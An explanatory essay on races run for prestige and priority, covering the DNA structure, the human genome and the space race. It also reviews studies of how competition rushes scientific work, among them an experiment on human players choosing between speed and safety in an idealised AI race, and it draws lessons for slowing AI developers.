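# Technology races run for prestige and priority: DNA, the human genome, the Moon and their lessons for AI

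## What is a race for prestige or priority, and how does it differ from a race for profit?

A technology race is a contest in which two or more states, companies or research groups pursue the same goal and each adjusts its pace to the others. In most such races the competitors want money or military strength. In some they mainly want to be first or to be admired, and profit matters much less or not at all. Three races of this kind are unusually well documented: the race to find the structure of DNA (1951 to 1953), the race between the company Celera Genomics and the public Human Genome Project to read all of human DNA (1998 to 2003), and the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union (1957 to 1969).

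Some people who study artificial intelligence have proposed slowing AI developers down by taxing their profits. Researchers look at these cases because such a tax may not slow developers who are racing for glory.

The non-monetary prize in such a race is what the winner gains apart from money, usually prestige for states and priority for scientists. The two work by different rules, though people often use the words interchangeably.

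### Prestige

In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (2022), the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart defines a state as having prestige when everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality. If every foreign minister privately doubts a country's rockets but assumes the others are impressed, the country still has prestige. Excellent rockets bring a country no prestige if nobody talks about them.

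Prestige is also positional, so a distinction loses value for each state as more states share it. Two enemies can both be safe if each can deter the other, but only one can be the leading power.

Why would a government pay for this? Barnhart gives two reasons. Citizens enjoy belonging to an admired nation and feel its decline as a loss of their own. Governments also expect influence to follow admiration. Senator Lyndon Johnson argued after the first Soviet satellite that countries would line up with whichever power they took to be the leader, and there was some polling to encourage him. French support for neutrality in the Cold War rose from 39 to 57 per cent in the year to October 1958. (France also went through a change of republic in those months, so the satellite can hardly take all the credit.)

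In a prestige race, each side invests in response to the other in order to be seen as superior. Barnhart contrasts this with an ordinary arms race, in which states invest to be safe. A government in an arms race wants to close a military gap, so it buys whatever best counters its rival's weapons, and it can do so in secret. Any threatening advance by an enemy will start an arms race, even if the enemy is much weaker or much stronger. Governments in a prestige race want to change what the world believes about who leads, so they look for feats that will impress. The competitors are close in rank, and the race usually starts when the state just below the top has a spectacular success in a field on which the top state's reputation rests.

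The timing also differs, because a threatened state arms quickly, while a leading state is content with things as they are and avoids spending money on display until its rank seems to be in real danger. Barnhart argues that it then tends to spend too much. President Eisenhower showed the initial reluctance. He called a race over feats in space "unnecessary, wasteful", but conceded more to it each year until he left office.

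The definition of prestige also explains which feats are worth racing for. The feat must be visible, since a secret success cannot change what people think other people think. A dramatic public event works best because everybody knows that everybody else saw it. The feat must also be hard for others to match, or it sets nobody apart. Finally, laymen must be able to see that it is remarkable, or they will have to wait for specialists to agree on what it means.

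Barnhart's best evidence for this is a comparison of how people reacted to a Soviet missile and a Soviet satellite in 1957. In August the Soviet Union announced that it had a missile able to reach any part of the globe, and the foreign press took little notice. Thirty-eight days later, on October 4, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, a ball twenty-three inches across with a simple radio transmitter and a battery good for three weeks. The missile mattered far more to anyone's safety, but people could hear Sputnik on their own radios and look for it through binoculars, and the satellite caused the sensation. Soviet engineers had planned a more sophisticated satellite but put it aside for one they could build in a month, so that they would be first.

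The Americans then learned the same lesson from the other side. By 1960 they had launched more satellites than the Soviets, with better instruments, and had little standing to show for it. Kennedy, as president, complained to his advisers about a costly instrument at Stanford that supposedly made the country number one in the world. He could not remember what it was. (It was a particle accelerator.)

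The framework rests mainly on a single case, which Barnhart picked because it suits the purpose, and the detailed evidence covers only American decisions up to 1962. The Soviet side of the race seems to have begun half by accident. Sergei Korolev, the chief rocket engineer, and his team pushed for the satellite, while Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, expected just another rocket launch and saw its propaganda value only afterwards. In the United States, the alarm was not purely a matter of national feeling. Pollsters found little panic among the public, and the Democrats, who needed an issue for the 1960 election, had strong reason to keep raising the subject. Still, the contrast between the missile and the satellite is hard to explain if security was all anyone cared about.

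### Priority

Priority is recognition for being the first to make a discovery or achieve a feat. It is the main form of reward among scientists, and the sociologist Robert K. Merton did much to explain why. His lecture on the subject, printed as *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (Merton, 1970), was prompted by *The Double Helix*, James Watson's 1968 memoir about the discovery of the structure of DNA. Watson wrote openly of wanting to beat a famous rival and win a Nobel Prize. Some reviewers concluded that modern competition had produced a new and rather unattractive kind of scientist.

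Merton thought this was bad history. Isaac Newton left at least twelve drafts of a defence of his priority over Leibniz in inventing the calculus. As president of the Royal Society, he appointed the committee to judge the dispute, filled it with his supporters and secretly wrote the preface to one of its reports. With Elinor Barber, Merton examined 264 cases in which two or more scientists had made the same discovery independently. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92 per cent had led to a serious quarrel over who was first, compared with 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Quarrels are an imperfect measure of ambition, and Merton suggests that they became less common because scientists had learned to expect rivals to reach the same result. But the figures don't support the idea that racing for priority is new.

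Merton attributed this behavior less to weakness in Newton's character than to the high value that science had come to place on originality. Early journals used this value to encourage scientists to publish. Many seventeenth-century scientists kept their results secret for fear of theft. Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the *Philosophical Transactions*, offered to protect their claim to have been first if they let him publish promptly.

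Economists later asked why a community would choose such a harsh rule. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David began this line of work, and Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) explained the reasoning in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*. Outsiders cannot see how hard a scientist works. If they paid for effort, an idle scientist could claim to have worked hard and failed, so the reward has to depend on results. But results are hard to rank, because once the winner has published, anyone can copy the answer and claim to have been nearly there. The practical solution is to give the credit to whoever publishes first and little or nothing to the runners-up. A useful side effect is that scientists have to give their discoveries away to get credit for them.

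If scientists were paid only for finishing first, most would earn little, since most entrants lose most races. Universities reduce this risk by paying a salary for teaching, whether or not the research succeeds. Credit is also divided more evenly than the winner-take-all theory predicts. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biologists who had been scooped, or beaten to publication by a rival working on the same problem. The winners received more attention, but the losers still received some credit.

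Priority and prestige overlap, since being first is often the surest way to look superior. But a scientist's peers award priority, and they can do so for a result that no layman would understand, while prestige depends on a wider public. A state can also win prestige without being first at anything, by owning the most or the biggest of something. Barnhart's examples include fifteenth-century cannons too large for armies to take with them.

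### How a race for profit differs

In a race for profit, the reward comes from customers, who have no particular reason to care who had the idea. Barba Navaretti and colleagues point out that a firm can make a fortune by finding a good use for a long-known principle, while the originator may get nothing. A rival who makes the same discovery later can still earn a good profit by taking a share of the market. A second team to publish the structure of DNA, or a second country to land people on the Moon, could not have hoped for a comparable reward.

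A race for a patent looks much like a race for priority, because a patent goes to whoever discloses an invention first and gives them an exclusive right to use it. *Science vs. Profit in Research* (Carraro, Pomè and Siniscalco, 2001) treats both as winner-take-all contests. That seems too strong as a description of business, because a company has to reveal something about its invention to get a patent, and rivals can use what they learn to find a substitute.

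The transistor shows how priority and profit can conflict within one laboratory. A group at Bell Laboratories discovered it in December 1947. The inventors had an interest in publishing quickly to secure their priority, but the company needed time to understand the device well enough to write its patent applications. Bell Laboratories kept the discovery secret for about seven months. It had good reason to if, as a later estimate suggests, some twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor just from knowing that one was possible.

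A firm racing for profit therefore has less reason to compete if it expects to earn less. A competitor who wants priority or prestige needs money only to fund the work, and may not mind where it comes from. In Carraro and colleagues' model, the commercial researcher usually earns more from success than the academic but can end up with a loss, whereas the academic is paid something whether or not the research succeeds. Most real competitors have a mix of motives, and the proportions differ considerably among the three races.

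### The three races in brief

**The structure of DNA, 1951 to 1953.** Three groups tried to find the structure of DNA: Linus Pauling's at the California Institute of Technology, Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin at King's College London, and James Watson and Francis Crick at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. They competed for scientific credit and a possible Nobel Prize. A polio charity paid for Watson's fellowship, according to *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid*, the short paper by Watson and Crick that ended the race on April 25, 1953. Crick belonged to a unit of Britain's Medical Research Council, which had earlier given him a studentship, according to the Francis Crick Institute's *About Dr Francis Crick*. Watson, Crick and Wilkins shared the Nobel Prize in 1962, four years after Franklin's death. Cobb and Comfort (2023), in *What Rosalind Franklin truly contributed to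 the discovery of the structure of DNA*, credit four people rather than one pair, describing Franklin as "an equal member of a quartet" that solved the problem.

**The human genome, 1998 to 2003.** The Human Genome Project was an international effort with about $3 billion in funding from governments and charities. Its planners, who first met in 1986, expected to finish around 2005. In 1998 Craig Venter founded Celera and announced that it would sequence the genome by 2001 for $300 million. Celera filed provisional patent applications on thousands of genes and charged customers for access to its data. The public project put its data online for free, and Celera became one of the biggest users. The two sides also fought bitterly over credit. President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair presided over a joint announcement in June 2000, and both teams published in February 2001, but their sequences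 were still drafts with many gaps and errors. The public project announced its finished sequence in April 2003.

**The space race, 1957 to 1969.** The Soviet Union achieved the early firsts, with Sputnik in 1957 and Yuri Gagarin's flight, the first human spaceflight, on April 12, 1961. Six weeks later, President Kennedy called for a Moon landing. He wanted to get there before the Russians or not go at all, and told the head of NASA in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space". Taxpayers paid for the race on both sides, and in the United States the cost peaked at more than 4 per cent of the federal budget. The race effectively ended when two American astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969.

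The space race is the hardest of the three to classify, because it grew out of missile programmes. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the new Soviet missile, and American planners had military uses in mind for their own satellites. But Eisenhower was confident that Sputnik posed no new threat. When he asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion to speed up missile programmes, he admitted that two-thirds of it was more to steady public opinion than to meet a real need. According to *This Time, Not for Prestige* (Center for a New American Security, 2017), Eisenhower regarded prestige as vanity, while Kennedy regarded it as what the Cold War was about.

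Celera was the only one of these competitors with investors waiting for a return, so it was the only one for which a fall in expected profit would have directly weakened a reason to race.

| Competitor | Credit or prestige | Profit | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DNA groups | Nearly the whole prize | Almost none | None |
| Human Genome Project | Credit, along with keeping the data free for all | None for the project itself | None |
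| Celera | Credit for Venter and his team | Gene patents and fees for data | None |
| United States in space | The main aim from 1961 | Marginal | Missiles and spy satellites in the background |
| Soviet Union in space | Strong among the engineers from the start, and in the government after Sputnik | None | The rockets came from the missile programme |

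## Does racing to be first make scientific work faster and worse?

Rewarding scientists for being first should make them work faster, but it may also tempt them to publish before the work is good. Famous races are weak evidence for either effect, because nobody can rerun the search for the structure of DNA with a single team and compare the results. Better evidence comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) compared thousands of projects in that field and found that biologists worked faster but less well on the most promising proteins than on less promising ones.

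### When to stop working

Hill and Stein start with a model of a scientist who decides how much to invest in getting a project started and, if it does start, how long to improve it before publishing. In structural biology, getting started means growing a usable crystal of the protein, which takes patience and a lot of luck. The scientist cannot see whether a rival is working on the same protein, or how far along the rival is.

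Once she has started, her expected payoff is

payoff = P × Q(m) × e^(−rm) × [πW + (1 − π)L]

P is the project's potential, meaning the credit it would bring if she did it perfectly. m is the time she spends on it, and Q(m) is the share of the potential she achieves in that time. Q rises with m, but more and more slowly. The term e^(−rm) discounts the reward at rate r for each year of delay, because she values credit now more than credit later. The bracket is her expected share of the credit. She gets W if she finishes first, which happens with probability π, and a smaller share L if she finishes second. Spending longer raises Q, but it also delays the reward and lowers her chance of finishing first.

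She should stop when another week would add less to the quality, in percentage terms, than it would cost her in delay and risk. For a scientist with no rivals, that point comes when Q′(m)/Q(m) = r, where Q′ is the rate at which quality is still improving. Hill and Stein show that two competitors who reason alike will both stop earlier, when

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(W − L) / (Δ[2W − g(W − L)])

Here g is the probability that the rival has also started, and Δ is the longest possible gap between their starting dates. The added term is what a scientist stands to lose by waiting while a rival may be about to publish. It grows when a rival is more likely, when the winner takes more of the credit, and when the two are likely to have started close together. A funder who wanted the knowledge and did not care who produced it would choose the same stopping point as a scientist with no rivals.

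The potential P no longer appears in the rule, so a large prize makes a scientist in this model hurry only because it has probably attracted a competitor. Scientists will spend more to start a more promising project, so more of them succeed in starting, g rises, and everyone stops sooner. The most important projects therefore end up the most rushed. Shrinking the whole prize would slow these scientists only by keeping rivals out, which matters for proposals to tax it.

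Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose one year of work achieves half of a project's potential, and each further year halves what is still missing. The discount rate is 10 per cent a year, the winner takes all the credit, and a rival may have started up to a year earlier or later. The rule then gives these stopping points:

| Chance that a rival has started | Years of work | Share of potential reached |
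|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 87% |
| 1 in 4 | 1.9 | 74% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.0 | 50% |

The model assumes that scientists agree about which projects are promising, that losing the race carries a penalty, and that quality comes from steady work. The last assumption suits protein structures better than a discovery that comes from one flash of insight. Hill and Stein cite a similar model by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in which scientists choose their sample size. More competition leads them to collect smaller samples, which makes their findings less reliable.

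### The test on protein structures

Structural biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and most journals have required this since the late 1990s. Unusually, software grades the quality of every structure in the archive in the same way, regardless of who produced it or how interesting the protein is. Hill and Stein combined three of these grades into an index. The first is resolution, which is similar to the sharpness of a photograph. The second is how well the proposed structure fits the tenth of the experimental data that the scientist set aside for checking. The third is the share of the protein's backbone that bends at implausible angles.

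They also estimated how promising each protein had looked before anyone solved it. They used facts available in advance, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result in its first three years. The prediction is rough, explaining about 18 per cent of the variation. They counted a project as a race if a second team had deposited its own version before the first team's became public. They measured speed as the time between the X-ray measurements and the deposit. This leaves out growing the crystal, often the slowest part, so the results on speed are less secure than those on quality.

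The main comparison covers about 16,000 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, each the first solved for its protein. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 10 per cent of the high-potential proteins were in a race, compared with 6 per cent of the low-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

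An obvious objection is that important proteins may simply be harder to solve. Allowing for the size of the molecule, which is a strong predictor of difficulty, reduced the effect on quality by only a tenth. Nor did careless scientists just gravitate to glamorous proteins, because the same laboratory head did worse work on the more promising projects. (The difference in speed was no longer statistically clear in that comparison.)

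The most convincing check uses scientists who had less reason to race. From the early 2000s, governments funded structural-genomics groups to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, against 83 per cent for everyone else. If important proteins were just harder to work on, quality should have fallen equally steeply with importance for both sets of scientists. It fell for both, but much more steeply for those who needed publications. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened projects by a little over four months.

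They regard 0.4 as a lower bound, since the structural-genomics groups may have cared somewhat about priority too. On unpromising proteins, where there was little to race for, the two kinds of scientist produced structures of about the same quality. This makes it harder to attribute the structural-genomics groups' better work on important proteins to other advantages, such as their larger teams, which would probably have helped with unpromising proteins too.

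The structural-genomics groups also show that speed does not depend only on racing. They deposited their structures an average of 0.6 years after the X-ray measurements, compared with 1.7 years for ordinary laboratories, because they seldom stopped to write a paper. Competition made the ordinary laboratories work faster, but their wish for credit had slowed them in the first place.

Hill and Stein then tested, in an experiment, whether the threat of a rival changes what scientists say they would do. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. Half read that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and the other half read that very probably nobody was. Those with a rival said they would submit a paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without. Those with a rival also planned fewer checks, but the difference was only 3.4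 per cent on average, and 5 to 10 per cent for the most important checks, such as repeating the key experiment.

These answers suggest that racing saves a third of the time and leads scientists to skip a few checks. But they concern an imaginary project, and scientists may not like to admit that they would cut corners. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, gave broadly similar answers, though fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied. Outside structural biology, a project's promise had less effect on whether researchers expected a rival, so important work probably suffers less there.

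### What losers lose, and what they fear

How much a scientist should hurry depends on the gap between the winner's and loser's shares of the credit. In their companion study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured this gap. They found 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had finished its structure before the winner's became public.

In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and at Leiden deposited nearly identical structures of the same protein complex a week apart in 2013. Irvine's structure became public two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper, in *Science*, received 52 citations in five years, and Leiden's, in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, received 39.

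Leiden's experience was fairly typical. Across all the races, 88 per cent of winners published, and losers were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to do so. Winners had a 32 per cent chance of appearing in one of the ten leading journals, and losers' chance was about 6 points lower. Losers also received 21 per cent fewer citations, so the winner took 56 per cent of the citations to the two papers and the loser 44. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the citation gap shrank to 4 per cent, so most of it came from editors' decisions.

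Scientists expect losing a race to hurt them far more than it does. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and to estimate how likely they were to be scooped and how much it would hurt them. They compared the answers with all the races in the archive, and with a smaller set closer to the imagined case, in which prominent work was scooped soon after it was finished.

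| | All projects or races | Closest match | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 21% | 13.5% | 59% |

These beliefs could account for a good part of the haste. In the invented project, with a three-in-four chance of a rival, both scientists would work for 2.2 years if they knew that the credit would split 56 to 44. If they expected 71 to 29, as the biologists in the survey did, they would stop after about 1.5 years. With accurate expectations, they would take about eight or nine months longer and work more carefully, even though the prize was the same.

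The fear has some basis, though. Hill and Stein counted only rivals with almost the same protein, and scientists may also worry about papers that overlap less closely with theirs. The main figures also leave out teams that were beaten before they had deposited anything. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams beaten after depositing, often because they broadened the project, and suffered a larger citation penalty of 28 per cent. Some others presumably gave up and left no record.

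The stakes are also higher for scientists early in their careers. In the five years after losing a race, they were 12 per cent less likely than the winners to publish anything else in the life sciences, and their later work received 34 per cent fewer citations. Winning does not guarantee credit either. When a little-known laboratory beat a prominent one, it received only 46 per cent of the citations.

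### Is the haste worth its cost?

A rough answer may be more useful than a better one that arrives later. A biologist who only wants to know what a protein does can often manage with an imprecise structure, and in an emergency a few months may matter a great deal. Hill and Stein accept that competition can increase effort and speed up publication, but they decline to say how much competition would be best.

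The harm done by rushing depends largely on whether other people can build on the rushed work. In 1960, the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 bird species. If he had feared a rival and stopped at 350, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. Similarly, the public genome project could keep filling the gaps in its draft. But to improve a poor protein structure, a scientist usually has to grow a new crystal and start almost from the beginning.

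Later versions of the structures closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But the best version arrived on average 4.1 years after the first, while racing had saved only a few months. The delay matters most for drug design, which needs high-resolution structures. About 35 per cent of first structures from ordinary laboratories did not meet a common resolution standard for that purpose.

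Hill and Stein estimate that repeating a structure costs about $120,000, and they count between 18,963 and 54,816 repeats since 1971, depending on the definition. The total cost is therefore between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. If each repeat costs anywhere from $80,000 to $160,000, the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The middle of that range is more than the whole budget of the Human Genome Project.

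The upper half of the range is hard to believe as a cost of repair, because it includes every repeat, and only 20,420 of them were later repeats that improved quality. Counting those alone gives at most $3.3 billion. Even that is too high if scientists would have needed some of the repeats without a race, or if second attempts cost less because they borrow from the first, as Hill and Stein concede they sometimes do. However, none of these figures includes the cost of drugs that arrived late.

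So racing in this field produced results months sooner, but other scientists spent years and probably more than a billion dollars repairing the damage. Structural biologists once had a sensible way to avoid this. In the field's early days, a scientist who announced that they had crystallised a protein could usually count on others not to work on it. In the model, this ends the race at the right moment, because once one team has a crystal, a rival only makes the work more rushed. The custom died out as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals have since tried to narrow the gap between winner and loser by promising to treat scooped papers like any others.

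### When the shortcut is dangerous

Scientists who skip a round of refinement would not necessarily skip a safety test, because a poor protein structure in a database does not injure anyone, while a badly tested rocket can kill its crew. In the model, a scientist loses credit only in proportion to the drop in quality, but an engineer could lose everything in an accident. Racers would probably be more careful if they would suffer from the accident themselves, but that reason for care does not apply when other people would suffer instead.

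We also can't learn much from the structures about outright mistakes, such as Linus Pauling's wrong structure for DNA, because the grades mostly measure how sharp and well-fitted a structure is. Hill and Stein give only a single anecdote with more at stake. Some volunteers in AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial accidentally received half doses, and Hill and Stein think time pressure was the likely cause.

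Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people choose between speed and safety in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and earned more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds.

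But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of ending with nothing.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. Their appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, also didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and people did behave differently in it. The regressions suggest that they chose Unsafe more often at this lower risk, as one would expect, although a caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

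The finding in the title came from an after-the-fact analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players who had fallen behind seemed more likely to choose Unsafe, but the evidence for this is thin. When both players had just chosen Safe, the effect of position was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

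There is much stronger evidence for the influence of the rival's last move. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the other player had just done so. This is still only a correlation and doesn't prove that one move caused the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. But it suggests that corner-cutting may spread from one competitor to another, which the model of scientists working in secret cannot represent.

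Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself made people less careful. The players also risked only their own points. A company or government whose shortcuts endanger other people would have less reason to hold back than the players did.

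## What did haste gain and cost in the race for the structure of DNA?

The competitors in the race for the structure of DNA left letters, drafts and dated notebooks, so historians can follow what each of them did in a hurry and what resulted. Cutting corners in this race meant skipping checks and using other people's results without asking them, and it put nobody in danger.

By early 1952 chemists knew that each chain of DNA has a backbone of alternating sugar and phosphate groups, and that every sugar carries one of four bases: adenine, thymine, guanine or cytosine. Nobody knew how many chains a molecule had, or whether the bases pointed inwards or outwards. The best evidence came from passing X-rays through a fibre of DNA and recording the pattern of spots on film. Because the pattern looks nothing like the molecule, a scientist must either calculate the structure from the spots, which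 is slow, or guess a structure, build a model of it and check whether it would produce the same spots. Franklin preferred to calculate. Pauling had used models to find the alpha helix, a coil that occurs in many proteins, and Watson and Crick wanted to find DNA's structure the same way.

### A model in a week

In November 1951 Watson went to a talk by Franklin at King's College. The chemist Aaron Klug, who later worked with her, went through her notes for the talk and wrote in *The Discovery of the DNA Double Helix* (2004) that she already thought DNA was probably a helix of two or three chains, with the phosphates on the outside. Watson took what he had understood back to Cambridge, where he and Crick built a model in a week. It had three chains, with the phosphates on the inside.

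When the King's group came to see Watson and Crick's model, Franklin asked where the water was. There wasn't any, because Watson had misunderstood a technical point and brought back the wrong figure for DNA's water content. John Randall, who ran the King's unit, was furious. Wilkins had to talk him out of writing to complain, according to a letter that the science writer Matt Ridley quotes. Sir Lawrence Bragg, the head of the Cavendish Laboratory, ordered Watson and Crick to leave DNA to King's.

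Watson and Crick lost more than a year of work on the problem because they hurried. They might not have solved it in that year anyway, since Franklin did not take her best X-ray photograph of DNA until May 1952.

### Pauling's triple helix

Pauling was probably the most famous chemist in the world and had paid DNA little attention. In *The Triple Helix*, his biographer Thomas Hager gives an almost daily account of what changed. On November 25, 1952, Pauling saw electron-microscope pictures of a related molecule at a seminar and guessed that DNA was a helix. The next day, after five lines of calculation with a pencil and slide rule, he wondered whether the molecule had three chains. He put the phosphates in the middle. They did not fit, so he bent and squeezed them until they more or less did. By December 3 he was telling a colleague he thought he had the complete structure.

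Pauling's collaborator, Robert Corey, then found that some of the atoms were still too close together. Somebody also asked where the sodium would go, since DNA forms a sodium salt and the core of the model had no room for it. Pauling assumed this problem would resolve itself. He and Corey submitted their paper on December 31, five weeks after the first calculations.

Pauling had taken far more care over the alpha helix. He worked on it on and off for more than ten years, and waited two years after the rough idea to publish while his laboratory measured the components precisely. For DNA he built no three-dimensional model and took no X-ray photographs of his own, relying instead on old ones that blurred together two different forms of the molecule. He did not even ask Corey to check the figures one last time.

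The worst mistake in Pauling's model was in basic chemistry. Hydrogen atoms on the phosphates formed the bonds that held the model's three chains together. But DNA is an acid, and under normal conditions its phosphates lose those hydrogen atoms and become negatively charged. Nothing would have held the chains together, and the charges would have pushed them apart. Watson and Crick confirmed this in a standard textbook that Pauling had written.

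Hager blames Pauling's mistake on hurry and pride. Pauling knew that other groups were after DNA and that whoever published a roughly correct structure first would get the credit. He had also held back the alpha helix because one X-ray measurement did not fit, and the measurement turned out not to matter, so with DNA he ignored the misfit between his model and the data.

Pauling later denied having raced Watson and Crick, so the view that he wanted priority is partly Hager's inference. The wish for priority seems to have made him publish early but not work harder. Once he had sent off the paper, he turned to a theory of magnetism, and his wife eventually asked him why he hadn't worked harder on DNA if the problem was so important.

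### A month in Cambridge

Pauling's son Peter, who was in Cambridge, showed Watson and Crick the manuscript around the end of January 1953. They saw the mistake within minutes and assumed that Pauling would soon see it too. They estimated that he was six weeks from the right answer, according to the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Pauling had beaten Bragg to the structure of the alpha helix, and Bragg did not want to lose again, so he let Watson and Crick return to DNA full time.

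In Klug's account, Watson then began with two chains running in the same direction. To match the X-ray evidence, which showed a pattern repeating every ten units along the molecule, he had each chain turn once every twenty units and set the two chains half a turn apart. That meant a twist of only 18 degrees between one unit and the next, which crowded the sugars together and made the model hard to build.

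In the second week of February, Crick learned the symmetry of Franklin's DNA crystals from a report on the work at King's. The crystals would look the same after half a turn about an axis at right angles to the fibre. Two chains fit that symmetry if they run in opposite directions, because each then takes the other's place when the molecule is turned over. Crick recognised this at once because the haemoglobin crystals he was studying for his doctorate had the same symmetry. Each chain now had to repeat every ten units, so the twist per unit became 36 degrees (360/10), which made the backbone easier to build.

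Watson still had to work out how the bases fitted together. He tried pairing like with like, and described a "very pretty model" in a letter to the biologist Max Delbrück, but this model was also wrong. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared an office with Watson and Crick, told Watson that he was using the wrong chemical forms of the bases. With the right forms, adenine fitted thymine and guanine fitted cytosine, and the two pairs had almost the same shape. The pairing also explained why DNA contains equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine, as the biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found. On February 28, about a month after seeing Pauling's manuscript, Watson and Crick had the double helix.

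Watson and Crick had little doubt that speed mattered, but Watson worried that the structure might be wrong. *Nature* published their paper in April, apparently without sending it to an outside reviewer. Watson recalled that Bragg's support was enough to get it accepted.

Hurried model-building produced three wrong answers and one right one. The wrong ones did little harm to anyone else, because Franklin, Watson and Crick, and Donohue each spotted one of the errors soon after seeing it, before anyone had built on it. Pauling conceded in April, two months after his paper appeared. Errors in rushed protein structures took far longer to correct.

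### What Watson and Crick saw of Franklin's results

Franklin's results reached Cambridge on three occasions.

| Source | What was useful in it | How it reached Cambridge | What Franklin knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her talk, November 1951 | Phosphates on the outside, and the crystal symmetry, which Watson did not understand | Watson was in the audience | She gave the talk |
| X-ray photograph, usually identified as Photograph 51, January 1953 | Clear signs of a helix, and the spacing of its units | Wilkins showed it to Watson at King's | Nobody seems to have asked her |
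| Medical Research Council report, written December 1952 | Crystal dimensions and symmetry | Max Perutz, who headed Crick's unit, had it as a member of a committee that inspected King's, and passed it on in February | She probably knew that Perutz had it |

Raymond Gosling, a doctoral student, took Photograph 51 under Franklin's supervision. In *The Double Helix*, Watson described seeing an X-ray photograph at King's as the turning point of the story. Many readers concluded that he and Crick had stolen the discovery from Franklin.

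Cobb and Comfort argued in their 2023 article that this gives the photograph too much weight. Crick did not see it before publication, and Franklin, the expert, had had it for eight months. They consider the report much more important. Cobb described their evidence in *Cobb and Comfort on Rosalind Franklin's contributions* (2023), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. A student at King's implied in a letter to Crick from early 1953 that Franklin knew Perutz had her results and did not mind Crick asking him about them. An unpublished article for *Time* treated the discovery as the joint work of both laboratories, and Franklin presented it that way at a Royal Society exhibition in June 1953.

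The letter is the best of this evidence, since the article and the exhibition show only how people described the work after it was finished. But it gives Franklin's attitude at second hand, and it doesn't show what she thought Crick wanted the results for. According to Klug, she had no idea in February that he and Watson were building models again, and Bragg had assigned the problem to King's. A scientist might happily let a colleague read her results without agreeing to supply data for a rival's model. Crick doesn't seem to have remembered her as very open. According to a catalogue note at the National Library of Medicine, he later speculated about what might have happened "if Rosalind Franklin had let us see the details".

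Cobb goes further in an article about his more recent biography of Crick, arguing that the breakthrough did not use Franklin's data at all. By his account, Watson and Crick spent a month fiddling with cardboard shapes and the rules of chemistry, and only afterwards saw that the result matched her measurements. This fairly describes how Watson found the base pairs, but it is hard to accept for the rest of the structure, since Klug shows that Crick worked out which way the chains ran from the symmetry in the report. In 1954 Crick and Watson wrote that without the data from King's their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible".

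The medical historian Howard Markel argues instead that Watson and Crick could never have found the structure without Franklin, and that they and others then covered up how much they owed her, IFLScience reports. The 1954 acknowledgement counts against a complete cover-up, though it came a year late and did not mention the symmetry.

So "theft" is too strong, but Watson and Crick did take a shortcut by using unpublished results to compete with the people who had produced them. King's did not receive their manuscript until March 18, when the structure was finished. Franklin lost the most credit, but she remained on good terms with both men and later convalesced at Crick's house. Cobb and Comfort found no sign that she felt robbed.

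### How much time did the race save?

Franklin was close to solving the structure herself. On January 19, 1953, she worked out that A, the drier of DNA's two forms, had two chains running in opposite directions. In February she returned to the wetter B form, shown in Photograph 51, and on February 24 she concluded that it also had two chains. In a draft paper dated March 17, the day before the Cambridge manuscript reached King's, she described two helical chains with the phosphates outside and the bases inside.

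Franklin had not realised that the chains of the B form also ran in opposite directions, or that each base pairs with one particular partner. Klug puts her "one and a half or two steps behind". He and Crick discussed it several times and agreed that she would have solved the structure, though in stages and not in one short paper. According to Markel, Watson and Crick thought she needed only a few weeks.

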